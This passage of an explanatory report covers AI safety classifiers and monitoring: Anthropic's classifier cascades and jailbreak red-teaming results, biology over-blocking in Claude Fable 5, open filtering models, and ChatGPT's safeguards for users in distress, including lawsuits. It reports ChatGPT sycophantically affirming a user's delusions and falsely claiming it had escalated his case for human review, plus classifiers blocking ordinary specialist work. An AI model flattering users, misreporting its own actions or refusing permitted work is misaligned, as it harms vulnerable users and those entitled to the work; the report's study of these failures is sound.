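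If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged and refused 0.05%. Frequent mistaken escalations are acceptable because each one only uses some extra computing.

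However, a violation that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. If the probe caught 98% of violations and the classifier confirmed 95% of those, the cascade would catch about 93% of all violations. The probe's threshold for flagging therefore has to be low.

Combining the two scores also stopped more attacks than either check alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits Yang's finding, in the first section, that two checks of different kinds share fewer misses than two language models do. Building a probe requires access to the model's activations, which developers have when they run an open model but normally lack when they reach a model through a company's interface.

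The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair (input and output) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
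| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The gain in protection is less certain because the counts are small. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, when about 19 would be expected at the older rate, which is stronger evidence that judging the whole exchange helps. The campaigns also differed in their prizes, and Anthropic replaced half of the questions partway through.

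Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Participants in the prize programme also found none for the cascade of two classifiers, but expert testers outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The older pair's rate on real traffic, 0.073%, is a closer comparison, and compared with that, the drop is about a third. The cascade with the probe refused slightly more than the cascade without it. All four rates include correct refusals, so the share of harmless requests that each system blocked must be somewhat lower.

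### Choosing a threshold

The table shows how the choice of threshold affects both kinds of error, using invented numbers for 100,000 messages, of which 100 are violations.

| Threshold | Violations missed | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 600 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 10 |

Each further violation caught costs more than the last. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 12 more violations and blocks 500 more acceptable messages, about 42 for each violation. Going from 0.5 to 0.2 catches only 6 more and blocks another 3,400, or about 570 for each. (Most blocked messages are acceptable even at 0.5, because violations are rare.)

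The best threshold depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a wrongful block. If one miss does as much harm as 100 wrongful blocks, a threshold of 0.5 minimizes total harm, which is equivalent to 8 × 100 + 600 = 1,400 wrongful blocks. If one miss does as much harm as 1,000 wrongful blocks, 0.2 is best. Sending flagged messages to a weaker model instead of refusing them also favors a lower threshold, because each wrongful block then does less harm.

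In practice, developers rarely know these ratios and set a limit on one kind of error instead. Sharma and colleagues capped the false alarms. On conversations of several turns from WildChat, for example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate. Among the pairs of input and output thresholds that stayed within the caps, they chose the one that caught the most attacks. For a rule about suicide, a developer might do the reverse, requiring a minimum recall and accepting the false alarms that come with it. (The next section covers OpenAI's classifiers for self-harm.)

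A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. Sharma and colleagues used improved methods to retrain their classifiers for the prototype's constitution. The new version's false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.7%, compared with the prototype's 44% refusal rate, and fewer of the sampled attacks succeeded. The attack comparison is somewhat biased toward the new version, because the testers had aimed those attacks at the prototype.

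### Over-blocking in specialist fields

A classifier that blocks few requests overall can still block many from people whose ordinary work resembles the forbidden topic. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers raised the overall refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Claude itself refused 3.6% of real users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, a harder, graduate-level set. Larger classifiers that were equally robust made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones lacked the knowledge to tell difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

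This became a public dispute in 2026 with Claude Fable 5. When its classifiers flag a biology question, the application sends the question to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked this way.

Independent benchmarks measured some of the safeguards' effect on performance. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, fell from 93.2% to 55.6%, dropping it from second place to ninety-fourth. The loss was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of tasks.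 The safeguards would therefore affect a user whose questions resemble GPQA much more than one who uses the model for general office work.

Anthropic had conceded in its launch announcement that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". It defends the strictness by pointing to the harm that a missed request could cause. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give somebody developing a biological weapon help unavailable elsewhere, and harmful requests in biology often look like ordinary research. Growing a dangerous virus, for example, is also a step in making some vaccines. A broad block let everybody else use the model weeks or months earlier than a precise one would have.

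In August 2026, Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests, after it spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with expert advice and retraining the classifier. The company checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful content, but its announcement gives no recall figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from a looser boundary. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. A separate Anthropic programme gives verified life scientists access to other Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

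Users also objected to Fable 5's hidden limits on work to develop frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. An application can offer its user another route when a block is visible, but a developer who does not know about the block may mistake the weaker answer for the model's best.

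A developer who builds on such a model should remeasure false positives from time to time. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test with exam questions, warns that the company can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model.

### Filters that developers can run themselves

Anthropic's classifiers enforce Anthropic's own rules. The filters on Sonnet 4.5 cover only a narrow category of content related to weapons, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, so the shop in the first section would need its own classifier to stop its assistant from commenting on competitors.

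Meta's Llama Guard (2023), an early open filtering model, labels both users' messages and a model's replies as safe or unsafe, using a set list of harm categories. Later filters were faster and more flexible.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and two versions. The generative version classifies a complete message or reply and writes the result as text. The streaming version classifies each token as the assistant writes it. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), most earlier open filters had to wait for the complete reply, so an application either delayed the reply or displayed it unchecked. Both versions have a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. A tutoring program for children could block controversial text and a news service could allow it, without retraining the model.

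The streaming version was trained on examples with a label for every token, which take more work to produce than examples with one label per reply. *NExT-Guard* (2026) presents a streaming filter that needs no token-level labels and no training of its own.

Fixed categories suit widely shared rules, such as those on violence, but are little use for the shop's rule about competitors, which is on no standard list of harms. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, reads a policy the developer supplies with each request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model reasons about the policy before it labels the text. The shop could write a page defining comments about competitors, with borderline examples. If the filter blocked too much, the shop could change the page the same afternoon, whereas Anthropic needed several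 weeks to revise the Fable 5 classifier.

This flexibility reduces accuracy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, the larger version was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%. Applying several policies at once is much harder than applying one, because small error rates compound just as they do over many replies. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples does better on complex tasks. A shop with a few dozen examples can't train such a classifier, but if it later collects thousands, a trained classifier will probably serve it better.

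Reasoning also takes time and computing power, which can make it impractical to run the model on every message, according to TechInformed. Developers can lower the reasoning effort or use a cascade. OpenAI uses a cascade in some of its own products, where a fast classifier first checks whether a message is about a sensitive topic such as biology. The shop could screen messages with a list of competitors' names and a small classifier, and send only the matches to gpt-oss-safeguard.

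A filter's published accuracy may not hold in every language. Sharma and colleagues added translations to their training data to widen its coverage, but a filter can still be much weaker in languages or dialects with few examples. This weakness can have little effect on the overall score. If 90% of violations are in English and a filter catches 95% of those but only 60% of the rest, its overall recall is still 91.5%.

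Benchmarks can have the same weakness. *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests the safety of Arabic language models by dialect and type of harm, uses the largest generative Qwen3Guard model to label text, so if that filter performs poorly in a dialect, it could distort the results for that dialect. A developer with customers in several languages should have fluent speakers label a sample of real messages in each language, then measure recall and false positives for each.

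## ChatGPT and users in distress: safeguards over long conversations

A user in distress usually isn't trying to get past a filter, unlike the people who disguised their requests to attack Anthropic's classifiers. But the warning signs may appear weeks apart in otherwise ordinary conversation, and a chatbot that responds well to the first can respond badly to a later one. OpenAI has published several accounts of how ChatGPT handles such conversations. Court filings and a former employee's analysis describe some of the same safeguards from outside the company.

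### Safeguards and admitted faults in August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post from 26 August, describes four main safeguards:

- Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse instructions for self-harm and respond with sympathy. They also direct anybody who expresses suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain.
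- Classifiers block replies that go against this training, with stronger protection for minors and for people who have not logged in.
- During very long sessions, ChatGPT suggests taking a break.
- When the system detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. They can ban the account, and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police.

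None of these safeguards brought another person into a conversation about suicide. The reviewers handled threats to others, and OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police because of the private nature of ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT could only urge the user to contact somebody, whereas the shop in the first section would have passed a customer in the same situation to an employee.

OpenAI admitted two faults in the same post. First, its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicide but, many messages later, write something its training should have prevented. The academic tests covered earlier found a similar decline for rules about style and format. Second, the classifiers sometimes underrated the severity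 of a text and let through replies they should have blocked. OpenAI said it was adjusting their thresholds.

Each fault makes the other more harmful. Suppose the model writes an unsafe reply to 1% of sensitive messages early in a conversation and to 5% late in it, and the classifier misses a fifth of unsafe replies throughout. The share of sensitive messages that get an unsafe reply past the filter then rises from 0.2% to 1%, though the classifier is no worse. OpenAI gave no rates for either fault, so outsiders cannot calculate the real figure. Lowering the classifier's threshold would cause more wrongful blocks, which here may cut off somebody who is asking for help.

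### The Raine family's allegations

On the day OpenAI published the post, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The complaint, summarised in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's "confidant and therapist", and that OpenAI documented the themes of the conversations in detail but never stopped the dangerous ones. It also alleges that OpenAI had technology that could identify such conversations, direct users to help and flag messages for human review. According to the complaint, OpenAI used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

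The problems OpenAI admitted, training that wears off and a classifier that gives too low a score, are technical failures. The family alleges instead that the company had the means to recognise the danger and decided not to act. If that is right, a more accurate classifier would not have helped, because nothing would have happened when it flagged the conversation. The public documents do not show whether the family is right. Establishing that would require OpenAI's internal records of which checks ran on Adam's conversations, what scores they gave and what the software did in response.

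### Allan Brooks and the flags in the transcripts

More public evidence is available about a case in which no one died. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs for about three weeks. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Brooks broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

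With Brooks's permission, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analysed the transcripts using some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 for studying users' emotional well-being. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that they labelled more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique.

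The transcripts are good evidence that OpenAI had tools that could have detected the problem, but not that it detected the problem and ignored it. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, writes that OpenAI's own safety tooling "repeatedly flags" the messages. Adler also told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". However, the published flags come from Adler's own analysis months later. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* describes the classifiers as applied retroactively, and adds that OpenAI had not committed to using them in practice. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI ran any of them on live conversations in May 2025.

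Adler reports no comparison with ordinary conversations, so the sample also does not show how useful the classifiers would have been as a live check. Many chatbots are too agreeable, and a classifier for agreement might flag many harmless replies. Even so, counting flags over a whole conversation could distinguish ordinary conversations from ones like Brooks's far better than checking single messages. Suppose the classifier flagged 20% of replies in ordinary conversations. Over 200 replies it would raise about 40 flags, and rarely more than 60 if the flags were independent. At the rate in Brooks's conversation it would raise 170. In practice flags would cluster, for example in role-play or when a user asks for encouragement, so a high count is a better reason to review a conversation than to block it automatically.

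Detecting a problem helps little unless somebody can act on it, and the failures to act are clearer. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation, and hours later that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to trigger a review or to check whether automatic systems had flagged anything. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the next gave generic advice about the chatbot's mistakes. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and again got no reply that addressed the details.

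OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Adler's recommendations include giving the model an accurate list of its own features, testing whether it describes them honestly, and staffing support teams to handle such reports. A developer can also make false promises of escalation less likely by giving the assistant a real tool for it. In the shop, for example, the assistant would call a function that adds the conversation to an employee's queue, and the application would confirm the escalation only after the case appeared there.

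In a later case, families of people killed or injured in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI that April. Michigan Public (2026) reports their claim that the shooter's account was flagged in real time for "gun violence activity and planning" and that OpenAI negligently failed to tell the authorities. If the claim is true, the detection worked and the dispute is about the threshold for acting on it. Under the policy OpenAI described in August 2025, the company might refer a case to the police if its reviewers judged the threat imminent and serious.

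### Rerouting and parental controls

After the August post, OpenAI first changed how the system responds once it detects distress. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), from 2 September, describes a router, software that chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model as the conversation develops. OpenAI planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Its tests had indicated that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently. By late October, OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

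Like Anthropic's fallback to another Claude model, rerouting allows a low detection threshold, because a user rerouted by mistake still gets a reply. But it does not help when the router fails to recognise a conversation as sensitive, and OpenAI published no recall figure for the router. The new model also receives the old conversation, including any bad replies, and the experiments on edited histories suggest that these can lead to more replies like them.

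The September post also announced parental controls. Parents could link their account to a teenager's if the teenager was 13 or over, switch off features such as memory, and receive a notification if the system detected acute distress. Rules for age-appropriate behaviour would be on by default. The notifications made it possible to involve a parent in a self-harm case, but only if the family had linked accounts. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature for adults in February 2026 that lets users choose a trusted contact who may receive a notification. The company also said it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

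### The figures from October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, and later that month it published test results. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version met OpenAI's standard for desired behaviour 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the version from 15 August, so failures fell by about three fifths. For long conversations, OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability".

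In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the replies, and the table shows the percentage that contained nothing OpenAI's policies forbid.

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7 | 97.6 |

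The two self-harm rows average 91% for the October version, which matches the post, but 84% for the August version, where the post gives 77%. OpenAI may have used a different set of conversations or a stricter standard for the post, but it does not explain the difference. A rise from 84% to 91% is still a substantial improvement, since it cuts failures by about 45%.

OpenAI's choice of test conversations probably exaggerates the gains, because it built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. If two models each fail on a random 10% of conversations, independently of each other, and a tester keeps only the conversations on which the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores about 90%, although they are equally good overall. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August version passed many of the tests, but part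 of the rise from 27% to 93% could still come from selection. The selection also makes the absolute scores lower than they would be in ordinary use, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

OpenAI also estimated that replies about self-harm and suicide that fell short of its standard became 65% less common in real traffic, where this kind of selection is less of a concern. The estimate depends on software finding rare conversations and grading them correctly, and OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers.

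The 95% figure for long conversations is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not specify what it measures. It could be the share of whole conversations without a failure, which would be a strong result, or the share of single replies without one. In the second case, a conversation with 20 sensitive replies would have only a 36% chance of containing no failures, assuming independent errors. The figure also cannot be compared directly with the 91% to show that ChatGPT does better in long conversations than in short ones, because the long conversations were a separate set that OpenAI selected for their likelihood of failure.

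Human experts provide some support for the automated results. On challenging self-harm conversations, psychiatrists and psychologists found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, an older model (n = 630). But any two experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A simple model gives a sense of what this means. If each expert independently reaches the right verdict with probability q, two of them agree with probability

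a = q² + (1 − q)².

If two experts agree on 71% to 77% of replies (a), each expert's chance of judging a reply correctly (q) is about 82% to 87%. An expert would therefore misjudge roughly one reply in six, assuming each reply has a single right verdict. Some disagreements may instead reflect different but reasonable clinical views. An automated grader's score of 91% or 95% therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's written definitions, and a clinician might well dispute some of the replies it passed.

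OpenAI also wrote the definitions, selected the conversations, built the graders and decided which results to publish. In a passage quoted on a blog at Santa Clara University, Adler warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. The October figures may still be accurate, and OpenAI itself disclosed several of their weaknesses, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests without the conversations and the graders.

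### How safety summaries work

ChatGPT can miss signs of risk that are spread across several conversations, even if it responds well within each one, because it may not have access to what the user wrote in another chat. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT on Monday about wanting to die, then opens a new conversation on Thursday and asks how to find new homes for two cats. Without Monday's conversation as context, the request about the cats seems ordinary.

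In May 2026 OpenAI described its solution, called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about earlier context that matters for safety. The system keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. In the example, the note might record that the user had described suicidal thoughts on Monday. ChatGPT could then answer the question about the cats and also ask how the user was doing. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use these notes to de-escalate, withhold dangerous details or suggest safer alternatives. Mental health experts helped decide when the system should create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it.

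Adler suggests nudging users to end very long chats and start new ones. A new chat loses the evidence that the user is at risk, but a summary can carry that evidence over without the old replies.

The May update also included new training to help ChatGPT recognise warning signs within a single conversation. OpenAI reported four improvements in "safe-response performance", all on tests it designed to be difficult, but gave no starting rates. If the percentages are relative increases in the share of safe replies, they limit how high the starting rates could have been, because the final share cannot exceed 100%. A 50% increase, for example, requires a starting rate of 67% or less.

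| Test | Improvement | Highest possible starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% |

The results for several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The actual starting rates could be far below these limits. Raising the share of safe replies from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90% is a 50% improvement in both cases, but the first would leave most replies unsafe. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting rate for the self-harm result in one long conversation must have been 50% or less.

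On either reading, the model before the update gave the intended response at most two thirds of the time in these long conversations about self-harm. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. Both results can be correct if the May tests were harder or used a different standard. The 95% figure would then apply only to long conversations like those in the October test, and ChatGPT still had serious weaknesses when the danger emerged gradually.

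OpenAI also checked the summaries themselves. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that two thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that about one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. The second case would be much worse, since a false summary can affect several later conversations. For example, if a summary left out that a novelist's suicidal character was fictional, the novelist could get guarded replies for days. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries, but an average over everyday chats would reveal little about the few users whose summaries were wrong.

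### Results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Newer models have not improved steadily on OpenAI's self-harm tests. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares seven models on one set of difficult examples based on real conversations. GPT-5.4 produced no forbidden content in 98.7% of them, compared with 91.7% for the later GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored slightly higher than Sol. OpenAI cautions against comparing these scores with those in earlier system cards, so these results don't show whether Sol is safer than the October 2025 model.

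OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards around the model. The classifiers in the finished product might catch some of Sol's failures, but the tests didn't measure how many.

The same system card contains a forecast closer to real use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new version of the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. Forbidden replies about mental health fell by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of the sample. The evidence for this change is modest, because OpenAI tested several categories and used a significance threshold that about one comparison in ten would pass by chance. The forecast also can't measure how a mistake by Sol would affect its later replies, because Sol wrote only the last reply and GPT-5.5 wrote all the earlier ones.

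OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests that come closer to the problem of gradual risk. They use conversations about self-harm and violence in which a harmful intention can be clear from the whole conversation but typically not from any single message. OpenAI ran the tests with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on every set. Astra also did better than Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including self-harm. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

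Outside researchers can test the finished product, including its surrounding safeguards, but they rarely do. One exception, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), used 56 conversations of 20 turns each to measure how far chatbots encourage or resist delusional and conspiratorial thinking. It compared replies from the ordinary chat interface with replies from the developer interface, because most tests cover only the developer interface. These conversations were still much shorter than the 300 hours Brooks spent talking to ChatGPT.

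### Missed crises and wrongful interventions

A missed crisis can end in death, which is a strong argument for a low threshold. But the number of people involved makes some responses impractical or dangerous. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week.

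Suppose a check on each user's conversations had 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate per week. It would find 1.14 million of these people and wrongly flag about 8 million others, so roughly one flag in eight would be correct. Spending five minutes on each flagged user would require about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Even a perfect check would produce 1.2 million cases a week, which would require about 2,500 reviewers. The small team that OpenAI described for threats to others could not cover self-harm as well. OpenAI accepts that useful recall means tolerating some false positives.

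What the system does after a flag therefore matters as much as the threshold. If it displays a crisis line or switches to a more careful model, 8 million false alarms are a nuisance. Notifying a relative each time would reveal millions of private conversations and could make things worse for a teenager whose distress comes from home. Sending the police to 8 million people by mistake would be unacceptable. Police visits can end badly even when the concern is justified. Nolan recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a man with schizoaffective disorder who believed that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside ChatGPT. Taylor's father called the police, hoping for a psychiatric evaluation, and officers shot Taylor after he reportedly charged at them.

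Human review reduces users' privacy even if the reviewer takes no action. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two users accuse OpenAI of misleading them about privacy. They allege that people at outside companies review millions of users' conversations without their consent. Users who expect strangers to read their messages may also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and then no check can detect those thoughts.

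These considerations favour low thresholds for mild responses and higher ones for responses that involve other people. A first flag could lead to a crisis line and a more careful model. Repeated or explicit signs could justify a message to a contact whom the user has chosen in advance, since that person already has the user's permission to know. Police referral would need a human decision about an immediate danger. OpenAI's safeguards have developed roughly in this direction, but the company has not published the recall or false positive rate of any of these steps, so outsiders cannot judge whether it has set the thresholds well. (A later section covers laws on companion chatbots.)

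### The lawsuits in December 2026

Many more suits followed the Raine suit, including seven filed in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), these seven suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (too eager to agree with users) and psychologically manipulative. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which includes Brooks's case, brought separate California cases into one proceeding that February. The proceeding began with twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

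The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026. One of the newest cases is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. The suit alleges that after Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March, ChatGPT romanticised death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Those conversations took place after the October 2025 update and before OpenAI announced safety summaries. If the allegations are accurate, the safeguards that failed were the improved ones rather than those OpenAI had already admitted were weak.

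The main legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The families argue that design choices that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which product liability law does not apply. If the court agrees, the families could still pursue their negligence claims, but would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

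The Tumbler Ridge suits are in federal court, where a judge has also allowed a case over a murder-suicide to run alongside a similar one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. OpenAI's published descriptions of its safeguards may therefore matter as much in those cases as the safeguards themselves.

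## Customer-service agents: checking business rules before each action

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

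The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, rejected this argument. It held that Air Canada is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology.

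The chatbot caused harm only through what it said, so a check on its actions wouldn't have helped. Catching the mistake would have required an output guardrail that compared the reply with the bereavement policy, and such a guardrail will sometimes be wrong because it has to compare meaning. Wrong actions are easier to catch. An agent requests a refund with a function name and a few values, which software can compare exactly with the company's records. A company needs both checks, because a customer may rely on an agent's promise of a refund, as Moffatt did, before a policy checker blocks it.

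### Passing the same task every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models follow business rules while serving a customer, using 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has a written policy in its system prompt and tools that read and change a simulated database. GPT-4 plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse, but it can offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.

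Each script leaves only one correct outcome. The agent passes if the final database matches that outcome and its messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as a total price. This makes scoring fast and objective, but it misses some policy violations. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process a return without first asking the customer to confirm it, a step the policy requires, and still pass.

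They also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass^k is pᵏ. At 90% per attempt, eight successes in a row have a 43% chance. To estimate pass^k from an experiment, the researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and average

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

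over all the tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For a task with six successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

The average does not show how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is still 90%. This agent is easier to manage because the company can find the kind of request it fails and send those customers to an employee.

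In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, passed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of passing the same task in all eight attempts, was just under 25%. If every retail task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have passed some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

Many of the successes depended little on the written rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the system prompt, GPT-4o's retail score fell by only 4.4 points, because most of the shop's rules were close to common sense. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Airline rules, such as those for baggage, depend on the cabin and the customer's membership level, and a model cannot guess them. Any business with unusual rules faces the same risk, since an agent can look competent on ordinary requests without using the policy.

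### Scores in 2026

Agents have improved a great deal since then. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, runs a later version of the test, *τ²-Bench*. On 29 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led its airline leaderboard with 79.9%. Changes to the tasks and the simulated customer probably account for some of the rise, because GPT-4o scores 43.8% on the later version, well above its 2024 result.

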